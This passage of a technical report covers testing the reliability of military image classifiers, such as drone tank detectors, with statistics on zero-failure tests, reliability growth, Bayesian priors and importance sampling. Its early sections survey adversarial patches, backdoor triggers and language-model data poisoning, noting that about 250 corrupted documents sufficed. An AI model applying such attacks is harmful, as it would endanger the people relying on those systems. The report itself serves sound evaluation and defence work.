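Random sampling can directly measure only rare inputs that occur naturally. Camouflage and decoys are much older than machine learning and often fool people too, so testers can at least use evidence from past wars to include them in a profile. Optimised inputs have no such history, because an attacker finds them by searching for weaknesses in the target model or a similar one. In *STROKE* (2026), attacks designed for one model transferred moderately well to related models and less well to models with a different architecture.

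A model with a *backdoor* performs well on clean inputs and fails only when a planted trigger appears, as *FIGhost* (2025) explains. A good score on clean test inputs is therefore no evidence that the model is free of backdoors. The trigger can be an everyday object, such as the mug that *DETOUR* (2026) uses to set off a backdoor in an object detector from various distances and angles. But *BadDet+* (2026) cites earlier work in which models trained with artificial triggers responded less reliably to physical ones.

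Tampering may work even when the training set is very large. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), about 250 corrupted documents compromised language models of every size tested, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. This result may not hold for image detectors. The origin of the training data probably gives a buyer better evidence about backdoors than any number of random trials.

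### How well attacks work outside the laboratory

Attacks that succeed on stored images often fail outdoors. Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*, tested printed patterns, called patches, in the California desert. They put patches on a Jeep and along its route and filmed the Jeep from a drone, mostly at 400 feet. They found no frame in 22 video sequences in which a patch worked, although a patch inserted digitally into the desert footage did work. Apparent size may be the reason, since changing a patch's relative size by about 10% in another digital test removed its effect.

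The paper calls the physical attacks "entirely ineffective", which is accurate for that test but hard to generalise, because some of the sequences contained no patch and all came from one site with one target vehicle. Even if 22 independent attacks had all failed, the 95% upper bound on the attack success rate would be 13%.

Du and colleagues (2021) got a very different result in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*. They put printed patches on or around three real cars and filmed them from above. The detector's average score for a car fell by 25% in the conditions least favourable to the attack and by 80% or more in the most favourable. They designed the patches using the detector itself and earlier images of the same two places, which an enemy defending a known town might also get. However, they compared the patched cars with bare ones, and in their digital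 tests random patterns alone lowered scores by 22% to 51%. Part of the outdoor effect may therefore come from having any printed sheet on or near the car.

A newer test is too small to settle the disagreement. Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026), in *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, photographed printed decals on two die-cast model vehicles. None of the 21 attacks within the planned range of distances succeeded, which gives a 95% upper bound of 13.3% on the success rate. The simulated success rate was 12.1%, so the result is consistent with both a useless decal and one that works as simulated. The 21 photographs show only seven poses, and counting each pose as one trial raises the bound to 35%.

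Other experiments report much stronger effects, usually at close range or on models:

- In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), a detector found a nearby pedestrian holding a blank sheet of paper with over 90% confidence, but failed completely when the sheet carried a patch.
- In *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks via a Joint Multi-Objective and Multi-Model Optimization* (2026), camouflage on a 1:18 scale model succeeded 66% to 73% of the time against three groups of detectors. That was lower than in simulation.
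- *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) describes 540 photographs of 30 kinds of printed patch. The patches worked against an undefended detector, but two of the defences tested largely removed their effect.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried to hide stop signs and speed-limit signs from the commercial sign-recognition systems in four recent car models. They tested 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, three times each. Twenty-eight never worked, and the other two, both against the stop sign on the same car model, worked every time. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the papers that introduced the attacks.

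The average of 6.7% is therefore a poor guide to what an enemy could achieve. Someone who picked a combination at random would usually fail, but someone who could rehearse on that car would find the two that work. (Three successes in three attempts still show only that the success rate is above 37%, at 95% confidence.)

Wang and colleagues also found that many attacks failed partly because three of the four car models kept a sign in memory for at least a minute after it disappeared from view. An attacker therefore had to hide the sign whenever the car might detect it. Creating a false sign is easier, because one false detection may be enough. If the drone had a similar memory, hiding a tank throughout the drone's approach would be harder than making the drone report a tank that is not there.

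An attack's success rate against one component can overstate or understate the risk to the whole system, which is a good reason to test the whole system. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites research showing that attacks can make a detector miss over 70% of objects without affecting how the complete vehicle drives. A low success rate against the detector can understate the risk, because an enemy can also attack the sensors, the data links or the surroundings. Nathaniel Bastian, a program manager at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, made this point in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* and added that nobody yet has a way to quantify the risk.

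Bastian's DARPA program, *SABER*, aims to build a team of attackers who can test military ground vehicles and drones under operational conditions. According to the program's description, the security risks of AI on the battlefield are "largely unknown" because nobody has demonstrated these attacks in operational settings. In May 2026 the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year contract that includes taking part in the program's field tests.

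### Claims that remain possible

A buyer can still make a probability claim by specifying the adversary. For example, the contract could require that attacks succeed less than 5% of the time when a trained team has one month, no copy of the software and printed patterns no larger than one square metre. If 59 independently designed attacks all fail, the testers can make that claim at 95% confidence. Each attack design counts as one trial, because 59 photographs of one failed pattern are closer to one trial than to 59. The claim covers only attacks like those that such teams would produce. It does not account for how likely the real adversary is to be stronger or to attack at all.

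The Department of Defense manual lists the live-fire attacks it requires but does not state how much access, time or skill the attacker has.

#### Expert attackers who adapt

Fixed attacks have often given false reassurance, so testers can hire experts who study the system's defences and change their methods when an attack fails. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) note in *AutoAdvExBench* that later analysis found more than thirty published defences against manipulated images ineffective. In *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026), one model had a perfect score against every attack that worked by querying it, but no model was completely robust to attacks transferred from other models.

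A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, and repeating it under varied conditions gives an estimate of how often that attack works. A failed attempt is weaker evidence. The experts choose each attack in light of the last one, so 59 failed attempts by one team are not 59 independent trials. They show only that this team found nothing with the access and time it had. Estimating the probability that other attackers would succeed requires a judgment about how the team compares with them.

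#### Success as a function of budget

Testers can report how the attacker's success rate rises with the resources allowed, instead of reporting a single number. These resources might include working days, access to the software, the number of attempts or the freedom to alter the vehicle. DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025) states that the program will give its attackers different amounts of information about the target to examine the effect of access.

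Shrestha and colleagues show how much freedom can matter. In simulation, they attacked 24 images with a model that outlines vehicles:

| What the attacker could do | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Use one printable decal for all vehicles | 42% |
| Use one decal for all vehicles, ignoring the limits of printing | 58% |
| Design a printable decal for each image | 100% |

The last row is an upper bound, because no real attacker knows in advance exactly which image the drone will record. But an army that tested only the first kind of attack would learn little about an enemy with more freedom.

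A budget curve needs a measurement date, because attacks take less effort over time. In March 2025, Carlini and colleagues asked AI agents to break 51 implementations of real published defences, and the best agent succeeded on 21%. Much stronger models are available now, so the same attack may need far fewer expert days. The data also don't determine the curve's shape beyond the largest budget tested.

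#### Proof within a small region

For some systems, engineers can prove that no patch within stated limits changes the result on a given image, even a patch nobody has thought of. Testers can then use random sampling again, because they only need to sample scenes and not the enemy's choice of patch. If the proof succeeds and the answer is correct on all 59 randomly drawn scenes, they can claim with 95% confidence that an allowed patch could cause a failure in fewer than 5% of scenes.

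That is the best of these claims where it is available, but current methods are far from supporting it for most images. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) tested a certified method for listing the objects in everyday photographs. At a guaranteed recall of 50%, the method's guaranteed precision was 56%, so in the worst case nearly half of the objects it reported could be wrong. Another type of certificate guarantees only that the system will give a warning when a patch would change the answer. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) notes that such systems often have to use their fallback procedure, which for the drone might mean sending the image to an already busy analyst.

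The guarantee in Zhou, Wei and colleagues' *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) likewise applies only to patched versions of certified images. The claim about random scenes does not cover an enemy who parks tanks in scenes where the proof fails, or one who uses larger patches, nets, smoke or any other method outside the stated limits.

### From hired attackers to a wartime enemy

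Hired attackers can have the software, its training data and the developers' help, while a real adversary may begin with none of these. If the hired attackers fail with full access, an adversary using the same methods without that access will probably fail too.

But the enemy has more time and more at stake, and it can learn from each engagement. It can note which tanks the drones ignored, copy whatever those tanks had in common, and perhaps recover a crashed drone to practice on. The drones' success rate then changes during the war, so a rate measured over one month of testing is not an estimate of the rate after a year of fighting.

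Newer attacks can be much more effective than older ones. *AdvSerial* (2026) compares patches designed against an old pedestrian detector by testing them on newer detectors. With three older types of patch, the newer detectors found over 95% of people. With the paper's own method, two of these detectors found only 64% and 67%. A test that used only the older patches would have made those two look much safer than they were.

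An adversary may also use something other than such patches. Hartnett and colleagues point out that someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign could cover it with a plastic sheet or knock it down. Evidence that printed patterns rarely work therefore doesn't rule out other methods, such as hiding a tank under a tarpaulin.

Testers can make their exercise more like a war by running several rounds and showing the attackers the results after each one. If the success rate is still rising in the last round, it clearly hasn't reached its maximum. If it has levelled off, those attackers may have run out of ideas, but a new team might have others.

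### One weakness in every copy

Because every drone runs the same software, a pattern that reliably hides a tank from one drone will probably hide it from the others.

Because of this, two fleets with the same average failure probability can perform very differently in a war. Suppose 20 drones each look for a different tank. If each misses its tank 5% of the time, independently, the fleet will find at least 17 of the 20 tanks about 98% of the time. Now suppose the drones never miss by chance, but there is a 5% chance that the enemy has found a pattern that hides every tank. The average miss rate is still 5%, but the fleet has a 95% chance of finding all 20 tanks and a 5% chance of finding none. A commander can plan for missing one or two tanks, but probably not for missing all of them at the start of an offensive.

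A backdoor also lets the enemy choose when the drones fail. The enemy can leave the trigger unused for years while the drones build up an excellent record, then display it on every tank on the same morning.

Using different software in different drones reduces this risk, though attacks can transfer between models, especially related ones. The Department of Defense manual also calls for testers to support ways to disengage a fielded system or return it to an earlier version when problems appear. Someone first has to notice that the drones are missing tanks. An earlier version may also have the same weakness if developers trained it on much of the same data.

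## Reliability growth and the Bayesian combination of evidence

A zero-failure test counts only trials of the version the army intends to buy. By the time that version exists, its developer has usually run many trials of earlier versions, often in a laboratory or a simulator. Discarding all of them seems wasteful if the operational test provides only 50 more. Reliability growth models fit a curve to the failures in these earlier trials as engineers improve the system. Bayesian methods combine several sets of trials and give each a stated weight.

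### The Crow-AMSAA model

In 1964 the engineer J. T. Duane noticed that when he plotted cumulative failures of aircraft accessories against cumulative test time on logarithmic scales, the points fell roughly on a straight line. Larry Crow later turned this pattern into a probability model, which the US Army Materiel Systems Analysis Activity (AMSAA) popularised. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015) calls the model the industry standard in American defence acquisition.

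In the Crow-AMSAA model, the expected number of failures by test time t is

N(t) = λt^β

The failure rate at time t is the slope of this curve, λβt^(β − 1). If β is below 1, the rate falls as testing goes on, which is reliability growth. If β is 1, the rate is constant, and if β is above 1, it rises.

Suppose n failures occur at times t₁ to tₙ in a test lasting T hours. The estimates are

β = (n − 1) / Σ ln(T/tᵢ)

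λ = n / T^β

An early failure makes T/tᵢ large, so failures bunched near the start produce a small β and therefore strong estimated growth. (The maximum-likelihood formula has n in place of n − 1, which biases β upwards in small samples.)

*Power law (Duane) model*, a page in NIST's statistics handbook, works through a 1,500-hour test with failures at 5, 40, 43, 175, 389, 712, 747, 795, 1,299 and 1,478 hours. The model takes the expected number of failures by time t to be λt^β. The values of ln(1,500/t) for the ten failure times add up to 18.61, so β is 9/18.61, or 0.48, and λ is 0.29. The failure rate at the end of the test is 10β/1,500 per hour, which gives a mean time between failures of 310 hours, about twice the 150-hour average over the whole test.

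The 90% lower bound on that final mean is 158 hours. If the testers instead treated the ten failures as coming from one unchanging design, the bound would be 97 hours. The improvement comes entirely from assuming that the failure rate followed the curve.

The estimate also depends heavily on the start of the test. The three failures in the first 43 hours contribute 69% of the sum of logarithms. If the testers attributed the failure at five hours to a loose cable and deleted it, the final estimate would fall from 310 hours to 269. Removing this early failure makes the finished system look worse because the system seems to have improved less.

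Growth data can replace a separate acceptance test. Ellner and Mioduski (1992), in *Operating Characteristic Analysis for Reliability Growth Programs*, proposed accepting a system if the lower confidence bound on its final mean time between failures (MTBF) meets the requirement. They showed that, for a given confidence level, the consumer's and producer's risks depend only on the expected number of failures in the test and the ratio of the final MTBF to the required MTBF. The method saves test time, but they recommend it only where the growth test reasonably reproduces mission stresses.

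### What the curve assumes

The model assumes that fixes reduce the overall failure rate, which would not hold if engineers kept introducing faults as serious as the ones they removed. It also assumes that test conditions stay the same. In a National Research Council example, engineers test and correct a system at low temperatures and then test it at high ones. Its measured reliability may fall even though it has fewer faults.

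The curve is also smooth, so reliability in the model rises even when nobody changes anything, whereas real improvement comes in steps when engineers install a fix. NIST's *NHPP power law* says the smooth curve has to be an adequate description over a long enough period, and that the failure rate must stay at its final level once improvement stops. A handbook from CSIAC (2013), a Defense Department information centre for software and cyber security, advises against using the curve to assess the latest version or to extrapolate if design changes make it fit badly.

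A newer family of models treats each cause of failure separately. When engineers correct one, the analyst reduces its failure rate by a *fix effectiveness factor*. For example, if a fix is 80% effective, a fault that caused one failure every 500 hours would cause one every 2,500 hours. These models can represent sudden improvements in reliability, but the factor often comes from expert judgment. If analysts ignore faults that have not yet appeared, their forecast is too optimistic.

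### Whether retraining is a fix

The Pentagon did not design its reliability growth methods for learned software. The 2009 edition of its handbook "is not intended to cover software reliability growth testing", according to the description on EverySpec, although software failures in a system test do count. DOT&E's *Reliability Growth Guidance 3.0* recommends particular planning curves for hardware and for hybrid systems, and puts systems limited mainly by their software in a separate category.

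Retraining fits the assumption about fixes poorly, because it can change a classifier's answers on inputs unrelated to the error. A *negative flip* is an input that the old version got right and the new version gets wrong. Ricci, Biondi and colleagues (2025) measured such flips in image classifiers in *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training*. They trained one network on 500 kinds of object and then a larger network on 1,000 kinds, including the original 500. On the original kinds, the error rate fell from 25.6% to 22.3%, but 6.1% of the images went from right to wrong, while about 9.4% went from wrong to right.

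Their own training method reduced the flips to between 3.5% and 3.8%. Both figures come from a demanding case, since they trained each network from scratch and doubled the number of classes. A drone developer who adds a few hundred examples of tractors to the training data would probably cause fewer flips.

Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared old and new versions of language models across five updates. The table shows the lowest and highest results among the five:

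| Benchmark | Previously correct answers lost | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 25% to 29% | −0.6 to +14.2 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 29% to 47% | +1.1 to +7.6 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 3% to 24% | +3.1 to +35.6 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 5% to 55% | +1.8 to +32.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 10% to 25% | +1.2 to +18.3 |
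| MBPP (programming) | 10% to 14% | +2.2 to +15.0 |

Accuracy rose in 29 of the 30 comparisons, but on every benchmark, each new version missed some questions that the old version had answered correctly. On the two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA, the old version had probably guessed some of those answers. The updates were also new releases rather than attempts to fix particular errors.

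Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026) followed the cycle of testing and fixing more closely in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*. They found situations where a driving model failed, generated more of them and retrained the model, repeating this for five rounds. In scenes where a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked vehicle, one model's collision-free rate rose from 39% to 77%. When they left out matching scenes without a pedestrian, the rate reached 94%, but only because the model had learned to brake indiscriminately. A growth curve based only on collisions would have shown this as the better result.

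Developers can mix old data into the training to limit the damage. Luo and colleagues did this in every round and accepted only versions whose error on ordinary driving was at most 10% above the original model's. *Self-Adaptive Anomaly Detection with Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback in Connected Vehicles* (2026) reports that, for detecting faults, retraining with some old data raised the average score on new data from 0.52 to about 0.65, and the score on old data never fell. However, an average can hide negative flips, as the image classifiers show.

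A classifier can improve on average over many rounds of retraining, and a growth curve may describe that trend well enough for planning. But the curve can't show that the latest version is better than the one before, because any single round might make the classifier worse.

Testers can check this more directly by comparing the two versions. If the new version fails on an image, either the old version fails on it too or the two versions disagree. So

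p of new version ≤ p of old version + d

where d is the chance that they disagree on a randomly drawn demand. Suppose 5,990 trials without a failure have shown that the old version's p is below 1 in 2,000. If the versions then agree on another 5,990 randomly drawn vehicles, the new version's p is below 1 in 1,000. The confidence is at least 90%, since each of the two claims has a 5% risk of being wrong. If nearly all the vehicles are civilian, measuring d does not even require labels. But a retrained classifier with flip rates like those above would fail this check at once, and would need a full new test.

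### The 2015 panel and the results since

The National Research Council set up its panel after years of disappointing tests. Half of the 52 major systems that DOT&E reported on to Congress between 2006 and 2011 missed their reliability thresholds, yet the panel found that all 52 went into full-rate production. The panel traced these failures mostly to designs that were already unreliable when developmental testing began. The Pentagon had relied on long system tests to raise reliability later, whereas commercial firms generally try to design it in from the start.

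The panel's main criticisms of growth models were that hours on test are often a poor predictor of reliability and that the models generally ignore test conditions. It judged them according to their use:

- For planning how much testing to buy, it considered them reasonable if the assumed growth is plausible for similar systems. In one example, planners aim for 90 hours between failures at the end of developmental testing. They expect 81 in the operational test, where new problems appear, and so leave a margin over the requirement of 65.
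- For tracking progress, it accepted them if analysts check the assumptions, but suspected that many programs were simply fitting curves and might do as well with ordinary regression.
- For forecasting, it did not support them without comprehensive validation, and expected that validation would usually show that they cannot predict far ahead.

Reliability results had not clearly improved by the time of the panel's report. In *Test and Evaluation for Reliability*, Freeman and Dickinson cite a 2015 assessment by the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, which found that only about 50% of the systems under oversight met their reliability requirements. Freeman and Dickinson describe this share as consistent over time. DOT&E's more recent figure of four systems in 11 concerns operational effectiveness, so it doesn't show whether the share meeting reliability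 requirements has since changed.

Some of the missed requirements were unrealistic. *DOT&E Reliability Course* (Avery, Bell and colleagues, 2016) describes a tactical vehicle that was required to travel 6,600 miles between serious failures, although the vehicle it replaced went about 1,200. The program later reduced the requirement to 2,400 miles. A pass rate of 50% therefore reflects how programs set requirements as well as how well contractors build systems.

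### Updating a belief about p

Fitting a growth model requires a sequence of failures, so Bayesian updating is more useful when earlier trials produced few or none. The assessor chooses a *prior*, a probability distribution for p before the test, and combines it with the test results to get a *posterior*, the distribution after the test.

For pass/fail trials, the usual prior is a beta distribution, whose density is proportional to

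p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1)

The chance of k failures and s successes is proportional to p^k × (1 − p)^s. Multiplying this by a beta prior with parameters a and b gives another beta distribution, with parameters a + k and b + s. The prior's parameters therefore work like counts of failures and successes from before the test.

Setting both to 1 gives a uniform prior, in which every value of p between 0 and 1 is equally likely. After n trials without a failure, the posterior probability that p exceeds u is (1 − u)^(n + 1). Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound of

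u = 1 − 0.05^(1/(n + 1))

With a uniform prior, 50 operational trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound on p of 5.7%. The classical zero-failure bound is slightly higher, at 5.8%, because the uniform prior has the same effect as one extra success. Unlike the classical bound, the Bayesian bound allows the assessor to say that, given the prior, there is a 95% probability that p is below 5.7%.

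Now suppose the developer also ran 200 developmental trials without a failure, under easier conditions. An assessor might decide that four of these are worth one operational trial. The 200 then count as 50, and the bound falls to 2.9%. Other weights give other answers:

| Weight of each developmental trial | Equivalent operational trials | 95% upper bound on p |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 5.7% |
| 0.1 | 70 | 4.1% |
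| 0.25 | 100 | 2.9% |
| 0.5 | 150 | 2.0% |
| 1 | 250 | 1.2% |

The trials are the same in every row, but the bound varies by a factor of almost five. If the requirement is 3%, the component passes at a weight of 0.24 and fails at 0.23. Nobody can measure the difference between those weights, so in effect the choice of discount determines the result.

The weight matters less when the operational test is long. Freeman and Dickinson give an example of a system that failed five times in 723 hours of early assessment and 49 times in 7,052 hours of operational testing. Both records give an estimate of about 144 hours between failures, and the operational record is so much longer that including the early one at any weight up to 1 would barely change the estimate.

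### Power priors and hierarchical models

Statisticians call a prior built this way a *power prior*, because the discount raises the probability of the earlier data to a power between 0 and 1. The chance of 200 successes is (1 − p)^200, and raising it to the power 0.25 gives (1 − p)^50, the chance of 50 successes. The discount applies to failures as well, so two developmental failures at a weight of 0.25 count as half a failure. Choosing a low weight is therefore cautious when the earlier results are good but lenient when they are bad.

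Assessors can also treat the weight as unknown and estimate it partly from the data. If the developmental and operational results agree closely, the weight rises. This works badly for rare failures, because two records without a failure look alike even when the underlying failure probabilities differ. If p were nearly zero in the developmental trials and 3% in operation, 50 operational trials would produce no failure 22% of the time.

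A *hierarchical model* is more useful when there are several groups of trials, such as different vehicles or test sites. Each group has its own failure probability, and the model treats these probabilities as draws from a shared distribution. If the groups turn out to be similar, each group's estimate moves strongly towards the average. If they differ widely, each estimate depends mainly on its own group's results.

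Suppose earlier data on many groups suggest an average failure probability of 5%, with a spread between groups that gives this average the weight of 20 trials, one of them a failure. A new group with no failures in ten trials then gets an estimate of (0 + 1)/(10 + 20), or 3.3%, instead of zero. Another with three failures in ten gets 13.3% instead of 30%. With only two or three groups, the spread is hard to estimate from the data, so the assessor's prior for the spread largely determines how far each group's estimate moves toward the average.

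Freeman and Dickinson point to a 2015 case study of the Stryker, an eight-wheeled armoured vehicle that the US Army uses in many variants. The study used Bayesian and classical statistical models to combine developmental and operational test data from across the variants. This is a favourable case for sharing information because the variants have much in common mechanically. A record of engine failures in the troop carrier is good evidence about the same engine in the ambulance, but no evidence about a gun that only one variant carries.

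The same approach could link a classifier's results in towns, forests and deserts. However, when testers have good reason to expect more failures in smoke, it would be risky to treat smoke as another draw from the same distribution. They could include the effect of smoke in the model, but would then need enough smoky trials to estimate it.

### Bayesian assurance tests

A prior can also shorten the test itself. DOT&E's planning guidance compares classical tests with *Bayesian assurance tests*, which use earlier information to set the length:

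| Failures allowed | Classical test | Bayesian test |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7,780 miles | 2,940 miles |
| 3 | 13,362 miles | 5,680 miles |
| 5 | 18,550 miles | 8,580 miles |

The guidance gives a consumer's risk of 10% for both kinds of test. The producer's risk is 5% for the Bayesian tests, compared with 58% for the classical test that allows one failure. The two plans define their risks differently, so the Bayesian tests' fewer miles and lower producer's risk are not necessarily an improvement.

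The classical consumer's risk is the chance that an unacceptable system passes, whereas in an assurance test it is usually the chance that a system which has passed is unacceptable. The classical figures in the table imply an unacceptable level of 2,000 miles between failures. A vehicle at that level would pass the 2,940-mile test 57% of the time and the 8,580-mile test, which allows five failures, 74% of the time.

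The Bayesian plan can still be sound if unacceptable vehicles are rare. Suppose 90% of candidates average 5,000 miles between failures and the other 10%, which are unacceptable, average 2,000. About 7% of the vehicles that pass the 2,940-mile test are unacceptable. If half of the candidates are unacceptable, that share rises to 39%. The low risk of accepting an unacceptable vehicle after such a short test therefore comes mostly from the prior belief that the vehicle was probably good.

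### Simulated trials

Simulation adds so many trials that discounting each by a fixed weight soon stops protecting the buyer. Even at a weight of 0.01, a million simulated trials without a failure count as 10,000, which lowers the upper bound on the failure probability to 0.03%, and the 50 operational successes barely affect it. More simulated trials make the estimate of the failure probability in the simulator more precise, but they don't reduce the difference between the simulator and the real world.

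It is better to account for that difference separately:

p in the field ≤ p in the simulator + m

where m is the chance that a demand fails in the field although the simulator shows a success. Suppose the testers recreate all 50 operational trials in the simulator, and both versions of every trial succeed. At 95% confidence, m is below 5.8%. But the operational trials alone already showed that p was below 5.8%, so on this calculation the simulator has added nothing.

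To get more from a simulator, testers have to compare more than passes and failures. They can compare sensor images, as with live firings, and check whether the simulator reproduces failures that have occurred in the field. A simulator that shows success in cases known to have failed should get little weight, however many trials it can run.

Luo and colleagues tested their driving model on a real car. The car passed the pedestrian safely in one of five runs before retraining and four of five afterwards. Simulation also showed an improvement, but if retraining had made no difference, a result at least this favourable on the real car would still occur about one time in ten.

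Automated software tests, another source of priors, raise a similar problem. Roltsch notes that 25 hours of scripted testing can contain as many transactions as 5,000 hours of use. But scripts may not reproduce the load of real users. Roltsch gives the example of HealthCare.gov, the US health-insurance website, which crashed at its 2013 launch with just a few thousand users.

### Priors from interested parties

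The most common objection to these methods is that someone has to choose the prior, and the developer often has the most information. Roltsch's methods start from a median estimate that may rest on "evidence or opinion". Suppose a developer proposes a beta prior with a = 1 and b = 1,000, which has a mean failure probability of about 0.1%. This is equivalent to adding 999 successes to a uniform prior. If two of the 50 operational trials then fail, the posterior mean is only 0.29%, although the observed failure rate is 4%.

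An assessor can check a prior by calculating how improbable the test result would be if the prior were right. Here the chance of two or more failures in 50 trials would be about 1 in 450, which is a strong reason to reject the prior instead of averaging it with the data. The check works only when failures occur. Fifty successes would not reveal an overly optimistic prior, because they are likely even if the failure probability p is 1%.

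The buyer can reduce the problem by fixing the prior before the operational test and having someone outside the program choose it. Conservative Bayesian inference goes further by using the least favourable prior that can be defended. Supporters of Bayesian methods also point out that the classical analysis makes its own choice, since ignoring 200 developmental trials gives them a weight of zero. A zero weight is hard to justify if the trials used the same frozen software and similar scenes.

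### Pooling unlike conditions

Combining trials from different conditions can hide how a system performs in the condition that matters. DOT&E advises testers not to simply pool and average data from different tests. To use additional data, a program must state in its test plan which conditions are acceptable, how it will combine the results and how it will score failures. It must score failures in developmental tests by the same rules as those in operational tests. Otherwise, a contractor's engineer might restart a frozen computer and carry on where an operational tester would record a failed mission.

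A single discount for all developmental trials is inadequate because the right weight varies with the condition. Suppose none of the 200 developmental trials included smoke, while five of the 50 operational trials did, and the component passed all five. The developmental trials may deserve nearly full weight for clear scenes, but they should get no weight for smoky ones. With a uniform prior, the 95% upper bound on the failure probability in smoke is 39%, however many clear scenes the developer adds.

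Trials of earlier versions of a classifier must be weighted with the same care. If the developer retrained the classifier after the 200 trials, the rate at which the two versions disagree is a better guide to the weight than a general impression that they are similar. Where the weight remains a matter of judgment, testers can report the bound from operational trials alone, the combined bound, and the weight at which the decision changes. The official can then consider a specific question, such as whether four of these developmental trials provide as much evidence as one operational trial.

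## Importance sampling and rare-event simulation

A simulator lets testers run the drone's classifier on far more scenes than they could film, but simulation is still too slow for measuring very rare failures. If a component fails with probability p, the failure rate observed over n independent runs has a relative error of about 1/√(np). Since np is the expected number of failures, a 10% error requires about 100 failures. At one run per second, this takes about 28 hours (100,000 runs) when p is 1 in 1,000, and more than three years (100 million runs) when p is 1 in a million.

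Rare-event simulation is meant to reach the same precision with fewer runs. The tester makes failures more common in the sample than in use, then corrects the estimate for the difference.

### Importance sampling

Let f(x) be the probability of input x under the operational profile. The tester draws inputs from a different distribution, q(x), that favours failure-prone inputs, and estimates p as

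p̂ = (1/n) × Σ F(xᵢ) × f(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

As before, F(x) is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, and the sum runs over the n draws. The ratio f/q is the weight of each draw, and it is less than 1 for inputs that the tester draws more often than they occur in use.

Suppose 1% of the scenes a classifier sees in use contain smoke, but testers make half of their 2,000 test scenes smoky. Each smoky scene has a weight of 0.01/0.5, or 0.02, and each clear scene has a weight of 0.99/0.5, or 1.98. If the classifier fails on 50 smoky scenes and no clear ones, the estimated failure rate is 50 × 0.02/2,000, or 0.05%. At that rate, a plain random sample of 2,000 scenes would contain about one failure on average. But if the classifier also fails on a single clear scene, the estimate nearly triples to 0.15%, because that failure counts 99 times as much as a smoky one.

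The estimate is unbiased, meaning that it equals p on average over repeated tests. Each draw produces input x with probability q(x) and contributes F(x) × f(x)/q(x). Multiplying these cancels q(x) and leaves F(x) × f(x), which adds up to p over all inputs. This works only if q(x) is above zero for every input that can occur in use and on which the component fails. *Scalable Importance Sampling in High Dimensions with Low-Rank Mixture Proposals* (2025) gives the same condition.

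The variance of the estimate is

(1/n) × [Σ F(x) × f(x)²/q(x) − p²]

where the sum now runs over all possible inputs. It is large if some failures are much rarer in the sample than in use. The ideal q would contain only failures, in the proportions in which they occur in use. Every weight would then equal p, and one draw would give the exact answer, but the tester would have to know p already to construct it.

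### An example that works, and how it breaks

Suppose that a component fails when a sensor error exceeds 4.75 standard deviations, and that the errors follow a normal distribution centred at zero. The chance of failure is about 1 in a million. If the tester draws from a normal distribution centred at 4.75 instead, half of the draws are failures. A failure at 4.75 has a weight of about 1 in 79,000, and more extreme failures have smaller weights. The relative error of the estimate is about √(5.4/n), so 540 draws are enough for a 10% relative error, compared with about 100 million under direct sampling.

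If the component also fails when the error is below −4.75, the true failure probability doubles to 2 in a million, but only about one draw in 10²¹ from the shifted distribution lands in the new region. The tester's 540 draws will again give an estimate of about 1 in a million with a reported error of 10%, and nothing in the data will show that this is half the true value.

This estimator is still unbiased, because the shifted distribution gives every value some probability, but that doesn't help someone who runs only one test. Only one draw in 10²¹ would reach the second region, and its weight of hundreds of trillions would make up for all the tests that missed it.

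A tester who knows about both regions can take half of the draws from a distribution centred on each, and 540 draws are again enough. Because the tester may not know about both, a common precaution is to mix some of the original distribution into q, as Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) do in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*. If a tenth of the draws come from the original distribution, no weight can exceed 10. This prevents a single draw from dominating the estimate, but it doesn't reliably find the missing region. Only 54 of the 540 draws would be ordinary ones, and if none of them produced an unexpected failure, the tester could conclude only that any missed region has a probability below 5.4%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a missed region with a probability of 1 in a million this way takes 3 million ordinary draws. The reduction in draws therefore depends on knowing, or assuming, where the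 component fails.

### The cross-entropy method

The *cross-entropy method*, which Reuven Rubinstein introduced in the 1990s, learns a good q from the simulator. The tester chooses a family of distributions, such as normal distributions with different centres, and a score that rises as a run comes closer to failure. In the one-sided example, the score is the sensor error itself:

1. The tester draws 1,000 values from the original distribution. The top tenth exceed about 1.28 and average 1.76, so the tester moves the centre to 1.76.
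2. The top tenth of the next 1,000 draws exceed about 3.04. The tester averages them using the weights f/q, so that the average reflects how common they are in use, and moves the centre to 3.32.
3. The top tenth now exceed 4.60, and the centre moves to 4.80.
4. More than half of the draws are now failures. The tester averages only those, which moves the centre to 4.95, and uses this distribution for the final estimate.

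The cross-entropy method is named after the measure of mismatch between the ideal q and the chosen family, which each update tries to reduce. The choice of family limits how good the result can be. For example, if failures occur on both sides of zero and samples are scored by the size of the error, the top tenth in the first round will lie on both sides and average about zero. A distribution with one peak cannot follow both groups, so it may stay near zero or drift by chance to one side.

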